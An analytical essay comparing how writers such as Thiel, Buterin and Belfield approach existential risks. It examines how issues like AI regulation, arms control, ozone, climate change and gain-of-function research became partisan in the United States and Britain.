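Peter Thiel makes a religious argument for fearing world government. He co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, and is a prominent backer of Donald Trump. In the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now*, an interview recorded in October 2024, he said that a would-be world dictator, the biblical Antichrist, would gain power by talking constantly about Armageddon. He argued that people would never choose total surveillance for its own sake but might accept it if they were frightened enough.

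Thiel prefers separate nations to a world state, whose power no outsider could check. He suspects that taxes there would be very high because nobody could leave. He also thinks stagnation leads to tyranny, because people in an economy without growth can gain only at one another's expense. He accepts that some technologies are dangerous, but thinks failing to develop them is more dangerous. In a 2025 interview quoted by d'Ancona, in *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*, he called one-world governance the "default political solution" to existential risks.

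Thiel's account of Bostrom is partly unfair. He told the Hoover Institution that Bostrom's solution would force people not to hold too diverse a set of views, but Bostrom considers changing people's motives and finds it mostly unpromising. Thiel also argues that people should worry more about a world state because so few do. That neglect is a reason to study the danger, but it doesn't show that the danger is likely. Bostrom sees much faster movement towards domestic surveillance than towards effective global governance. The superpowers spent decades in fear of nuclear war and still agreed on only limited disarmament. This evidence supports Thiel's fear of surveillance more than his fear of a single world government.

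By July 2026 the argument had become more pointed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, describes an essay by Thiel and Sam Wolfe in the religious journal *First Things*. The essay portrays the Antichrist as a kindly administrator who uses climate change, AI and nuclear war to justify sweeping authority. Thiel calls campaigners such as Greta Thunberg and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky the Antichrist's "legionnaires". He thinks they mean no harm but are helping to build institutions that a tyrant could use.

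Lichtenberg observes that this Antichrist looks very much like the people who want to regulate Thiel's companies. The argument could be correct even though it suits Thiel, so the more serious criticism concerns its effect on politics. Parties can bargain over how strict an AI safety test should be, but this will be much harder if one side thinks any such test prepares the way for the ultimate evil.

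### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shares the fear of concentrated power but takes catastrophic risk more seriously than most technology enthusiasts. In *d/acc* (2025), he proposes "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and favouring those that don't need central control. He argues that free societies do best when defence is easy, because people who are easy to attack turn to whoever offers protection, and the protector may never give up power.

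Buterin rejects Bostrom's freedom-tag scenario because he thinks the people at the centre are often the source of the danger. He points to the possibility that government-funded research caused the COVID-19 pandemic, and to the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. He also thinks vaccine mandates and compulsory distancing caused a political backlash that could last for decades. In a 2023 essay quoted by Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, he objected to plans that depend on "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power".

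He is also unwilling to let companies build whatever they like. He argues that decentralized technology leaves everyone exposed to catastrophe without attention to defence. He rejects a general slowdown too, since the people who cheated would get ahead.

The criticism Buterin found most convincing came from AI safety researchers, who told him that dangerous AI might arrive before the defences did. He responded by supporting legal liability for harm from AI. If that proved too weak, he would support the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. One way to do this could be to make industrial AI chips run only if three major international bodies all signed a weekly approval covering every chip at once. This power is limited, but it is a form of global governance, so if AI is dangerous enough, Buterin's position is somewhere between Thiel's and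 Bostrom's.

### Whether the market can do the job

Thiel made an earlier version of his argument in a speech at the Oxford Union, where he partly blamed slow technological progress on scientists' fear of their own inventions. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at CSER, replied in the Vox article *There's no libertarian approach to preventing the end of the world*. Belfield spends much of his time asking technologists to consider their responsibilities, and he answered that he doesn't usually find them too fearful.

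He also denied that his field simply wants to slow everything down. He listed efforts to speed up low-carbon steel and concrete, vaccine production, and research on understanding AI systems. But he thinks speed alone will not keep people safe, and that governments also need to raise safety standards in biological laboratories, test high-risk AI systems, and make treaties on climate and nuclear arms.

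Economics gives Belfield's view some support. A company that makes a laboratory safer pays the full cost, but almost all the benefit goes to people who pay it nothing. Competitors that skip the precaution can charge less. Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario has the same structure, and he suspects that a private gain of less than 1 per cent of income could tempt half the world's population into a harmful act. If it took a gain of 2 per cent to tempt people instead of 1, that would prevent disaster only where the gain fell between 1 and 2 per cent.

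Belfield's title still claims more than his article establishes. He mainly answers Thiel, and he cites Thiel's 193-acre retreat in New Zealand as an example of a fend-for-yourself attitude. He does not discuss a version of libertarianism in which nobody has the right to endanger a neighbour's life without consent and courts enforce this strictly. He also does not reply to the fear of a world state, although the treaties he recommends require states to cooperate without merging.

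### Remedies from the left

Thiel, Buterin and the Enlightenment essay focus mostly on the harm states might do. Much of the left worries at least as much about companies, so it would change who owns and directs dangerous technology.

One option is public ownership. If the pursuit of profit drives companies to take risks with other people's lives, a public laboratory without shareholders could wait. But governments compete too. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was a public programme, and many of its scientists joined because they feared Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. Bostrom points out that they kept working after Germany's defeat. In *Liberalism in the Anthropocene*, Ignatieff similarly complains that progressives who blame environmental damage entirely on capitalism overlook the environmental devastation and public-health failures of the communist economies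 after 1945.

Another option is to limit corporate power by breaking up large companies, restricting what they may build, or requiring outside inspection. Breaking them up could backfire when the danger comes from a race. In Bostrom's example, the leading developer of superintelligence must choose between releasing its system before it is safe and losing to somebody less careful. Adding competitors makes that choice harder. A single public developer would reduce the pressure to release early, at least within one country, but it would also concentrate the power that Buterin wants to spread. The left is divided on this between those who want the state to control industry and those who distrust large institutions of any kind.

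Democratic control of research would address a different problem, which Bostrom notes: the people who allocate science funding may have different priorities from the public that provides it. A citizens' panel could decide whether a risky experiment is worth doing, much as Cremer and Kemp want citizens to judge policies on existential risk. The public paid for the Manhattan Project but had no such control over it, and after the war the scientists who wanted international control of atomic energy had little influence.

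Open debate can also spread dangerous knowledge. In the late 1970s *The Progressive*, an American left-wing magazine, published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, argued that secrecy let the nuclear establishment carry on as usual. He was probably right that officials escape scrutiny when only they know the facts. But it would be reckless to publish a simple recipe for a pandemic on the same grounds, so a citizens' panel might have to make some decisions using information it could not share with other citizens.

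### Four remedies for engineered pathogens

An engineered pathogen makes the trade-offs easier to compare. Assume that everybody accepts the danger and the government is considering four policies.

| Remedy | Who pays | Who gains power | What may offend the left | What may offend the right | Danger left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory screening of DNA orders | DNA suppliers and their customers | Regulators and large suppliers | Secrecy, and an advantage for big companies | Regulation of business and research | State weapons programmes, suppliers in other countries, unfamiliar sequences |
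| Liability with compulsory insurance | Laboratories and companies that create the risk | Courts and insurers | Private insurers decide which risks are acceptable | Lawsuits and forced purchases | Deliberate attackers, armies, damage too large for anyone to pay |
| Wider surveillance | Taxpayers, and innocent people whom the police investigate | Police and intelligence agencies | Police power over minorities and dissidents | State intrusion into homes and businesses | Programmes run by the state itself, and honest accidents |
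| Public investment in vaccines and clean air | Taxpayers and perhaps owners of buildings | Health agencies and their contractors | Public money for privately owned patents | Taxes, building rules and possible mandates | Very contagious pathogens, and those that spread by other routes |

Compulsory screening would require companies that make DNA to order to check each sequence against those of known dangerous organisms, and to check who the customer is. A company that does this voluntarily has higher costs than a rival that does not, so careful companies might welcome a rule that binds everyone. Bostrom goes further and suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies should provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that not just anyone could buy a synthesis machine. A libertarian would object that the government was protecting a few companies from competition. A socialist might reply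 that so few suppliers should be publicly owned.

Liability appeals to people who trust courts more than regulators. Buterin, discussing liability for AI, likes its generality and notes that libertarian-leaning economists often support it. Its weakness is that nobody can pay for the largest disasters, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue or be sued. Suppose a laboratory has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic that would cost $10 trillion. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If the laboratory could pay at most $1 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected loss is only $10,000 a year, so it has far too little reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance narrows the gap, but no insurer could pay $10 trillion. The government would have to cover the rest, and conservatives could object to that public subsidy.

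Buterin also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if a dangerous AI takes it over. Applied to pathogens, this would make a DNA supplier liable when an attacker misused its service, which would give the supplier a reason to screen its customers even if no rule required it.

Surveillance could catch an attacker whom neither screening nor a lawsuit would stop, but it would also flag many innocent people. Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million may be an undeterrable mass killer. One in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide. A system that correctly classified 99.9 per cent of people would find nearly all of them, but would also flag about 8 million innocent people, roughly 1,000 for each real threat. Bostrom predicts the public would accept locking up 100 innocent people for every genuine plotter after the destruction of a few great cities. This system's ratio would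 be ten times as high, although further investigation could clear many of the suspects. Monitoring only people who work with dangerous pathogens would produce far fewer false alarms.

Vaccines and clean air work no matter who releases a pathogen or why, so they also protect against accidents and natural outbreaks. Buterin imagines a new pandemic in 2042. Filters and ventilation have already slowed the spread of disease, pocket devices detect the virus in the air, and instructions for making a vaccine are available within weeks. The pandemic disappears even though only 60 per cent of people follow the basic advice on masks and staying at home.

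Several modest measures can have this effect together. An outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If that average starts at 3, clean air that cuts transmission by 45 per cent reduces it to 1.65, and masks that cut it by another 45 per cent reduce it to about 0.9. If the average starts at 10, the same two measures leave it at about 3 and the pathogen keeps spreading. Mirror bacteria could be worse still, because vaccines depend on the immune system, which might not recognize such bacteria, and filters in buildings would not protect crops.

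No single policy in the table is enough, but screening and clean air work well together because screening reduces the number of attacks and clean air reduces the damage they do. These two policies are also the easiest to agree on. Bostrom recommends better air filters and outbreak monitoring, and Belfield supports faster vaccine production. These writers disagree mainly about what to do if such measures fall short.

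### Which of these disputes are about left and right

The disputes about who pays for clean air, who owns vaccine patents and whether DNA suppliers should be public or private follow the usual left-right lines. They concern taxes, property and the regulation of business. The choice between liability and regulation also largely follows these lines, although trial lawyers and insurers have interests of their own. Legislators' preferences for hard or soft governance mostly follow them too.

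People's views on surveillance depend more on their attitude to liberty and authority than on whether they are left or right. A left-wing civil libertarian and a right-wing gun owner could both refuse a freedom tag, while a communist official and a law-and-order conservative might both find uses for it. But YouGov found that Republicans trust the police with technology more than Democrats do, so an American proposal that relied on the police could well become partisan. Individuals can also be hard to place. Thiel, for example, fears a global surveillance state but co-founded a company that Lichtenberg describes as a surveillance business.

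Foreign inspectors and binding treaties divide people who put national independence first from people who would give it up for more safety. In the United States and much of Europe, the nationalists are now mostly on the right, with notable exceptions. The host of Thiel's Hoover interview reminded him that Adrian Vermeule, a conservative law professor at Harvard, has argued for continent-wide government on Christian principles. Bostrom points out that, in theory, one dominant superpower could impose the necessary controls on everyone else. Nationalists in that country might much prefer this to a treaty among equals.

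A single pathogen bill could raise all three disputes if it combined, for example, a levy on DNA suppliers, new police powers and treaty inspections. A libertarian, a socialist and a nationalist could each accept two of these parts but vote against the bill because of the third. Splitting the bill would let different majorities pass different parts, if party leaders allowed their members to vote that way.

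## How a shared danger becomes a partisan issue

Party leaders often have no position on a new danger, so their members can vote as they like, but this freedom tends not to last. An issue usually becomes partisan in roughly the following stages, though the order varies and many issues never go through all of them. Mirror bacteria, which few voters have heard of, are a hypothetical example here.

1. Nobody owns the issue. Neither party has a record on mirror bacteria, and voters don't associate them with either side.
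2. Several groups define the problem. One describes a weapon that a hostile state might build, another describes reckless research by companies, and a third sees an excuse for officials to control science.
3. A well-known politician adopts one of these definitions. This works as a party cue for supporters, and it also tells opponents which position to distrust.
4. Companies, unions and campaigners who stand to gain or lose look for allies, usually in the party they already work with.
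5. Somebody proposes a remedy, which revives an old dispute about taxes, regulation, race or national independence.
6. Ordinary supporters take up their leaders' position. A politician who would like to compromise now risks punishment from their own voters.

### Early AI laws in the American states

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied the early part of this process in American state legislatures, which considered about 150 bills on AI between 2019 and 2022. They identify four "partisan triggers", any of which can set the parties against each other:

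- how people define the problem;
- which policy tools they propose;
- which stakeholders take part;
- which "policy subsystem" the issue ends up in.

A policy subsystem consists of the officials, interest groups and experts who work on an established subject, such as insurance or criminal justice, and their usual ideas about its problems and solutions. AI affects many such subjects, so a bill's sponsor has some choice about which subsystem to place it in. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". A bill on facial recognition, for example, could be about policing, which divides the parties, or about privacy in schools, which divides them less.

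In December 2021 they invited 7,355 state legislators to answer a survey, and 129 legislative offices in 44 states did so by early 2022. Of these, 65 per cent thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Nearly all (96 per cent) wanted careful management of AI. The parties differed more over who should do the managing and over particular uses of the technology:

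| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support a law on privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer hard governance (formal regulation) | 67% | 38% |
| Risks of self-driving vehicles outweigh the benefits | 28% | 31% |
| Risks of police use outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% |
| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits | 65% | 29% |

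Most of the other Republicans preferred soft governance (53 per cent), while 8 per cent wanted the industry to regulate itself. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less willing than Democrats to expand the government's own expertise in AI.

Only about 2 per cent of the legislators replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. With roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, the margin of error on a gap between the parties is about 17 points. The 29-point gap over hard governance is therefore unlikely to be chance. But a survey this small could easily miss a ten-point gap over whether to start regulating, so the lack of a significant difference on that question is only weak evidence that the parties agree.

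### Idaho's unanimous law and Colorado's party-line vote

Jacobson and colleagues also followed four sets of bills through committees and floor debates. In 2019 Idaho's Republican-dominated legislature unanimously passed a law on algorithms that help courts decide whom to release before trial. The law lets anyone inspect the documents behind these tools and bars the companies that make them from claiming trade secret protection.

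The bill had less support at first, when it required proof that the tools were free of bias. Some committee members denied that racial bias was a problem. A representative of Idaho's defence lawyers called the danger theoretical and said that the existing bail system was already clearly unfair to the poor. The bill only narrowly got out of committee. Its Republican sponsor then dropped the requirement on bias and argued for transparency alone, which nobody in either party wanted to oppose.

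He also had help from the American Bail Coalition, a trade association of companies that insure bail, which was central to drafting the bill. Its members lose business when courts release people without bail, so they had a reason to make the algorithms harder to use. Republicans who usually listen to business heard an established industry ask for regulation.

In 2021 Colorado considered a bill against discrimination by insurers' algorithms. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for it. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for radical changes. No academics testified. The debate was about race and business regulation, on which the parties had long disagreed, and the bill passed on a party-line vote.

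A year later the same legislature restricted facial recognition, with some Republican support. This law was stricter than the insurance law, which relied on companies to test and report on themselves, because it temporarily stopped police forces and schools from acquiring new systems. Strictness alone therefore can't explain the partisan split. Six academics testified in favour of the restrictions, only two witnesses opposed them, and the state's association of police chiefs encouraged a pause. The sponsors had also combined policing with education, an example of subsystem shopping.

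Agreement on a mild law may hide disagreement about further regulation. In 2019, with support from both parties, Illinois required employers to tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews and to get their consent. When Democrats and a Republican ally proposed in 2021 that some employers also report applicants' race, a small group of Republicans voted against it. Jacobson and colleagues call this kind of early agreement a "pseudo-consensus". Some Democrats may have accepted the mild law as a first step, while some Republicans may have hoped that no further regulation would follow.

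The cases cover only bills that became law, so they can't show how often partisanship killed a bill. They also differ in several ways at once, including which party held power and which industry objected. None was about existential risk. A bill to prevent loss of control over advanced AI might avoid the dispute over racial bias that split legislators in Colorado. But if it required binding regulation, it would run into one of the largest disagreements the survey found over how to govern AI.

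### Nuclear arms under Reagan and Gorbachev

Nuclear war threatened people in both parties, but it still became a partisan issue. After Ronald Reagan took office in 1981, his administration expanded the nuclear arsenal, and some of its members talked loosely about fighting a nuclear war. *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, by Wittner, describes how the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign won the Democratic Party's support during the protests that followed. A voter in 1984 could reasonably have thought of arms control as a left-wing cause.

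In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It required both countries to dismantle all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 300 to 3,400 miles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Clears Last Big Hurdle on INF Treaty*, this meant dismantling 650 Soviet missiles with three warheads each and 429 American missiles.

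Conservative Republicans strongly opposed the treaty when Reagan signed it. Senate vote-counters expected 12 to 18 senators to vote against it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit* (1987). But the House endorsed it 393 to 7, as Reagan noted in a *Radio Address to the Nation*, and the Senate approved it 93 to 5 in May 1988. Four of the five opponents were Republicans, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported.

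A president whom most conservatives trusted gave the decisive signal to support the treaty, and Democrats had already wanted an agreement. It was also an election year, and according to an article in The Foreign Service Journal (2012), Republicans could present the treaty as proof that "peace through strength" worked. The Soviet Union gave up more missiles than the United States did, and few American voters stood to lose money or jobs.

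Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium* (2018), explain why a hawkish president finds it easier to get such a treaty approved. In their model a country divides its resources between the military and everything else. If it spends a share *m* on its military and its adversary spends a share *n*, each politician values the result at

(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* ÷ (*m* + *n*),

where *g* is how much the politician cares about being strong relative to the adversary. Hawks have a higher *g* than doves. Suppose both countries spend 0.25, and a treaty would reduce this to 0.20. If *g* is 0.64 for a dove and 1.44 for a hawk, the values are:

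| Outcome | Value to the dove | Value to the hawk |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1.07 | 1.47 |
| Both countries keep the treaty | 1.12 | 1.52 |
| The adversary cheats and still spends 0.25 | 1.08 | 1.44 |

A dovish president may prefer a treaty even if the adversary cheats, because it frees money for other things, while a hawkish president prefers it only if the adversary will comply. Most senators know less about the adversary than the president does, so they can infer from a hawk's signature that the treaty is probably safe, but they can infer very little from a dove's.

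A dovish president can still win approval for a treaty by offering what Kreps and colleagues call a ratification premium, usually more military spending on something the treaty doesn't cover. Barack Obama got the New START treaty through the Senate by agreeing to a major modernization of the nuclear arsenal. Jimmy Carter came close to a similar bargain over the SALT II treaty, but a series of crises made the Soviet Union look less trustworthy and made the required premium too large. The INF Treaty fits the theory fairly well, though it is not one of their cases.

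Partisanship affected the terms of arms control more than whether it happened. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations kept the language of strategic stability but used it to support reductions that favoured the United States. The INF Treaty removed the missiles it covered and lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it.

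### Ozone

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers, who used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, disputed the science at first, and in 1980 they formed an alliance to resist further regulation. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

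The Reagan administration was divided over how to respond to ozone depletion. Donald Hodel, the Secretary of the Interior, reportedly suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency wanted a treaty, and the president's economic advisers found that preventing skin cancer was worth more than the controls would cost. Reagan chose the treaty. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and the Senate approved it the following March by 83 to 0. In Britain, Margaret Thatcher, a Conservative prime minister who had trained as a chemist, argued for stricter limits.

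The cues thus came from leaders on the right, and the environmental movement already agreed. The cost fell mainly on a few chemical companies and their industrial customers. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had endorsed international limits in 1986 and could hope to sell the substitutes. Most consumers hardly noticed the change. Action followed quickly, and countries later agreed to phase out CFCs almost completely. Scientists now expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040.

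Republican leaders and industry both favoured the treaty, so this case alone can't show whether the leaders' support or the cheap remedy did more to keep the issue out of party politics. A later episode helps a little. In 1995 Tom DeLay, a leading Republican in the House, introduced a bill to repeal the American phase-out. It failed, perhaps because companies had already paid for most of the change and didn't want to go back.

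In 2022, the Senate considered the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol. The amendment limits hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but are powerful greenhouse gases. American manufacturers again supported the limits and expected to profit from the substitutes, but this time 27 Republicans voted against and 21 in favour. The treaty, the industry and the type of remedy were much the same as in 1988. The clearest difference was that the problem was now climate change. Industry support still won enough Republican votes for the amendment to pass 69 to 27.

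### Climate change in the United States

Before 2001, Republican politicians had already fought over climate policy, but their voters were much less divided. *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) used ten annual Gallup polls of just over 1,000 people each, which included a question on whether the effects of global warming had already begun. The answers for March 2026 are from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* The last column applies the variance formula from the comparison of AI polls.

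| Year | Democrats who say the effects have begun | Republicans who say so | Gap | Variation explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 points | 1% |
| 2004 | 57% | 42% | 15 points | 2% |
| 2007 | 70% | 46% | 24 points | 6% |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 points | 17% |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 points | 29% |

The 2026 figures may not separate independents from party supporters in the same way as the earlier ones, so the last row is only roughly comparable. In 2001, a person's party barely predicted their answer, much as it now does little to predict fear of human extinction from technology. The Republican figure then fell sharply between 2007 and 2010, a period in which Obama became president and the House passed a bill to limit emissions. McCright and Dunlap note that doubt about climate change had become a test of loyalty for Republican candidates by the 2010 election.

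Answers to Gallup's question about causes changed just as much. In 2001, 52 per cent of Republicans and 72 per cent of Democrats attributed rising temperatures mainly to human activities. By 2026, the figures were 28 per cent for Republicans and 90 per cent for Democrats.

Liberals and conservatives who said they understood global warming very well were further apart in their views than those who did not. Over the decade, McCright and Dunlap found that 83 per cent of liberals who claimed a very good understanding thought the effects of global warming had begun, compared with 64 per cent of other liberals. Among conservatives, 36 per cent of those who claimed a very good understanding thought so, compared with 46 per cent of the rest. This may be because people who follow a subject closely also hear more from the leaders and media they trust.

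Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who followed the news were more likely to doubt climate change, but following the news made no difference to what conservatives believed about evolution. The likelier explanation is that politicians were arguing about the climate in the news, because if conservatives simply distrusted science in general, following the news should have had a similar effect on both beliefs. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, similarly found in polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 that people divided by party only as they became familiar with their leaders' positions.

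Researchers disagree about which leaders made Republican voters more sceptical of climate science. McCright and Dunlap emphasize conservative think tanks and fossil fuel companies, which promoted a small number of sceptical scientists, and Republicans in Congress, who attacked mainstream climate science after winning control in 1994. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, find that much of the shift came from Republicans reacting against messages from Democratic leaders. They compared nearly 200 opinion polls with news coverage and ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans. An essay from the Breakthrough Institute similarly argues that Republicans heard about the dangers mostly from politicians they opposed.

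These accounts are compatible, since a Republican could hear Al Gore's warning and a Republican senator's denial in the same broadcast, but they suggest different lessons. If sceptical Republican leaders were the main cause, someone worried about a new danger should try to keep such leaders from publicly dismissing it. If the reaction against Democrats mattered more, a famous Democrat's support could hurt the cause even if no Republican opposed it.

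Climate policy would have been difficult even without polarization. Its costs fall on coal, oil and gas companies, on the places that depend on them, and on anyone who buys fuel. In July 1997, when the public was far less divided, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries from limits on emissions. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol but never asked the Senate to approve it.

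Some action followed, most of it by Democrats. The 2009 emissions bill passed the House with only eight Republican votes and never reached a vote in the Senate. In 2022 Democrats passed large subsidies for clean energy without any Republican votes, and in 2025 Republicans repealed many of them. The Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that 87 per cent of Democrats and 31 per cent of Republicans now want the federal government to do more. It draws on the survey of 3,524 adults in Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026). The gap has never been below 51 points in the ten years Pew has asked this question.

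### Britain's different path

Britain's parties took much longer to divide over climate change. Thatcher warned about greenhouse gases in 1988, and David Cameron made the environment part of his effort to modernize the Conservatives after he became their leader in 2005. Labour's Climate Change Act of 2008 bound future governments to cut emissions, and only a handful of MPs voted against it. A Conservative government strengthened the Act's target in 2019. British emissions are now roughly half their 1990 level, though part of the fall came from factories moving abroad.

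Besides the difference in cues, Britain had lost most of its coal mines by 2008, for reasons that had little to do with the climate, so a party had fewer miners and mining towns to defend. Both countries have first-past-the-post elections and two large parties, so these features are evidently not enough to make climate change partisan.

British voters were not entirely united either, as their answers about the likely causes of extinction showed. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal the 2008 Act. The issue had become partisan after seventeen years of agreement between the main parties, but by then Britain had already closed its last coal-fired power station.

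### Covid-19 and gain-of-function research

American politicians agreed on much at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Governors of both parties closed schools in March 2020, and the Senate passed a relief package of about $2 trillion by 96 to 0. But Donald Trump had already accused Democrats of politicizing the virus, and he soon pressed for an early reopening and said he would not wear a mask. Democratic leaders generally supported masks and longer closures. Supporters of the two parties came to differ widely in how dangerous they thought the virus was and what precautions they took.

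Closures hurt many more people than action on ozone did. Restaurant owners lost customers and parents lost childcare, while many office workers could stay at home on full pay. So people had their own reasons to dislike closures, whatever their leaders said.

Voters don't always follow their party's leader, as the response to COVID-19 vaccines showed. Trump's administration paid for much of the vaccines' rapid development, and he could have presented them as a Republican achievement. Yet when he recommended vaccination at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, some of the crowd booed him. Partisanship still influenced who got vaccinated, with Republicans less likely than Democrats to do so. In Florida and Ohio, excess deaths among registered Republicans rose above those among registered Democrats after vaccines became available to all adults.

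The pandemic also made a partisan issue of gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. Scientists had argued about such work since 2011, when two teams made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Obama's administration paused federal funding for some of these experiments in 2014, and Trump's lifted the pause in 2017 and introduced a special review. Neither decision caused much dispute between the parties.

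Gain-of-function research became a partisan issue once politicians started arguing about whether the Covid virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. The American government had funded some coronavirus research there through an intermediary. Republicans such as Senator Rand Paul accused Anthony Fauci, whose institute had provided the money, of supporting gain-of-function work. Fauci denied that the experiments met the official definition, and many Democrats defended him. Asking for tighter controls on such research could now sound like taking a side on Fauci, China and the origin of Covid.

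Tighter controls on gain-of-function research would directly burden a fairly small number of virologists and their laboratories, so this dispute can't be explained mainly by a large industry protecting its profits. Blame for Covid was enough to make it partisan. Controls nevertheless became stricter under both parties. Joe Biden's administration announced a broader review policy in 2024. In May 2025 Donald Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and certain other countries, and a pause on such research elsewhere until officials had written a new policy. The partisan fight produced some of the stricter rules that people had wanted since 2011, but scientists who see the rules as revenge for Covid may be less willing to help make them work.

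### Whether partisanship prevents action or changes its form

Some action remained possible in all of these cases, despite partisanship. But Democratic presidents had to concede more to get arms control, American climate policy shifted towards measures that one party could pass alone, and fewer people used vaccines that the government had already bought. Partisanship matters more when a remedy has to last longer. Two governments can destroy a class of missiles in a few years, but cutting emissions or keeping a dangerous kind of experiment under control requires sustained work by successive governments.

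Suppose a policy has to last for 20 years, or five presidential terms. One party introduces it at the start of its term, the other would repeal it on taking office, and each has an even chance of winning each election. The policy's chance of surviving the next four elections is (1/2)⁴, or about 6 per cent. If the opposing party had only a one in ten chance of repealing it on taking office, the risk at each election would be 5 per cent, and the policy's chance of surviving all four would be 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent. A weaker policy that both parties will leave alone may therefore do more good over 20 years than a stronger one that only one party supports.

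Repeal is harder in practice than in this calculation, because a new president also needs Congress and people get used to benefits. The Democrats' clean energy subsidies paid for factories in many Republican districts, and in 2024 eighteen House Republicans asked their leaders to keep some of the subsidies. The law Republicans passed the next year ended support for wind and solar early but kept it longer for nuclear, geothermal and batteries.

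## The politics of advanced AI in the United States, 2025–2026

American socialists and nationalists have signed the same statements about superintelligence, and almost the whole Senate has voted against a measure that large technology companies wanted. AI is therefore the best current test of whether a coalition against an existential risk can include both the left and the right. The test is imperfect because people join this coalition for different reasons. Some fear that AI will escape human control and kill everyone. Others are angry about lost jobs, electricity bills, harm to children or the power of a few billionaires. Many people share several of these concerns, but a law that lowers electricity bills does not help keep a dangerous system under control.

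Signing a statement also commits people to much less than voting for a law, which has to specify what is illegal, who enforces it and who pays.

### The Senate's 99–1 vote

On July 1, 2025, the Senate removed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI from Donald Trump's tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have been a sweeping case of preemption, in which federal law displaces state laws. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reports that Microsoft, Meta and two White House technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, had supported the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it, according to Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025).

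The 99-to-1 vote against the moratorium exaggerates how far senators agreed. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had championed the moratorium and tried to save it through a deal with fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* explains that the deal would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted certain state laws. When the deal collapsed, Cruz voted against the moratorium, but he still did not appear to favor state regulation. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* reports that he blamed the defeat partly on "radical left-wing groups" that wanted to "mandate woke AI". Opposition did cross party lines, however, and Newser points out that Cruz left out the many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had opposed the moratorium.

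The moratorium's leading opponents based their case on harms other than extinction. Blackburn warned that it could let large technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives", according to MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*. She wanted Congress to pass laws on children's safety and online privacy before it blocked state AI regulation, so she didn't object to preemption in principle. The Democrat Maria Cantwell, who co-sponsored the amendment, spoke of robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving vehicles in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

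The senators agreed that states should remain free to pass AI laws, but not on what those laws should say. A conservative from Tennessee and a progressive from Massachusetts could both vote to preserve that freedom and expect their own states to write quite different rules.

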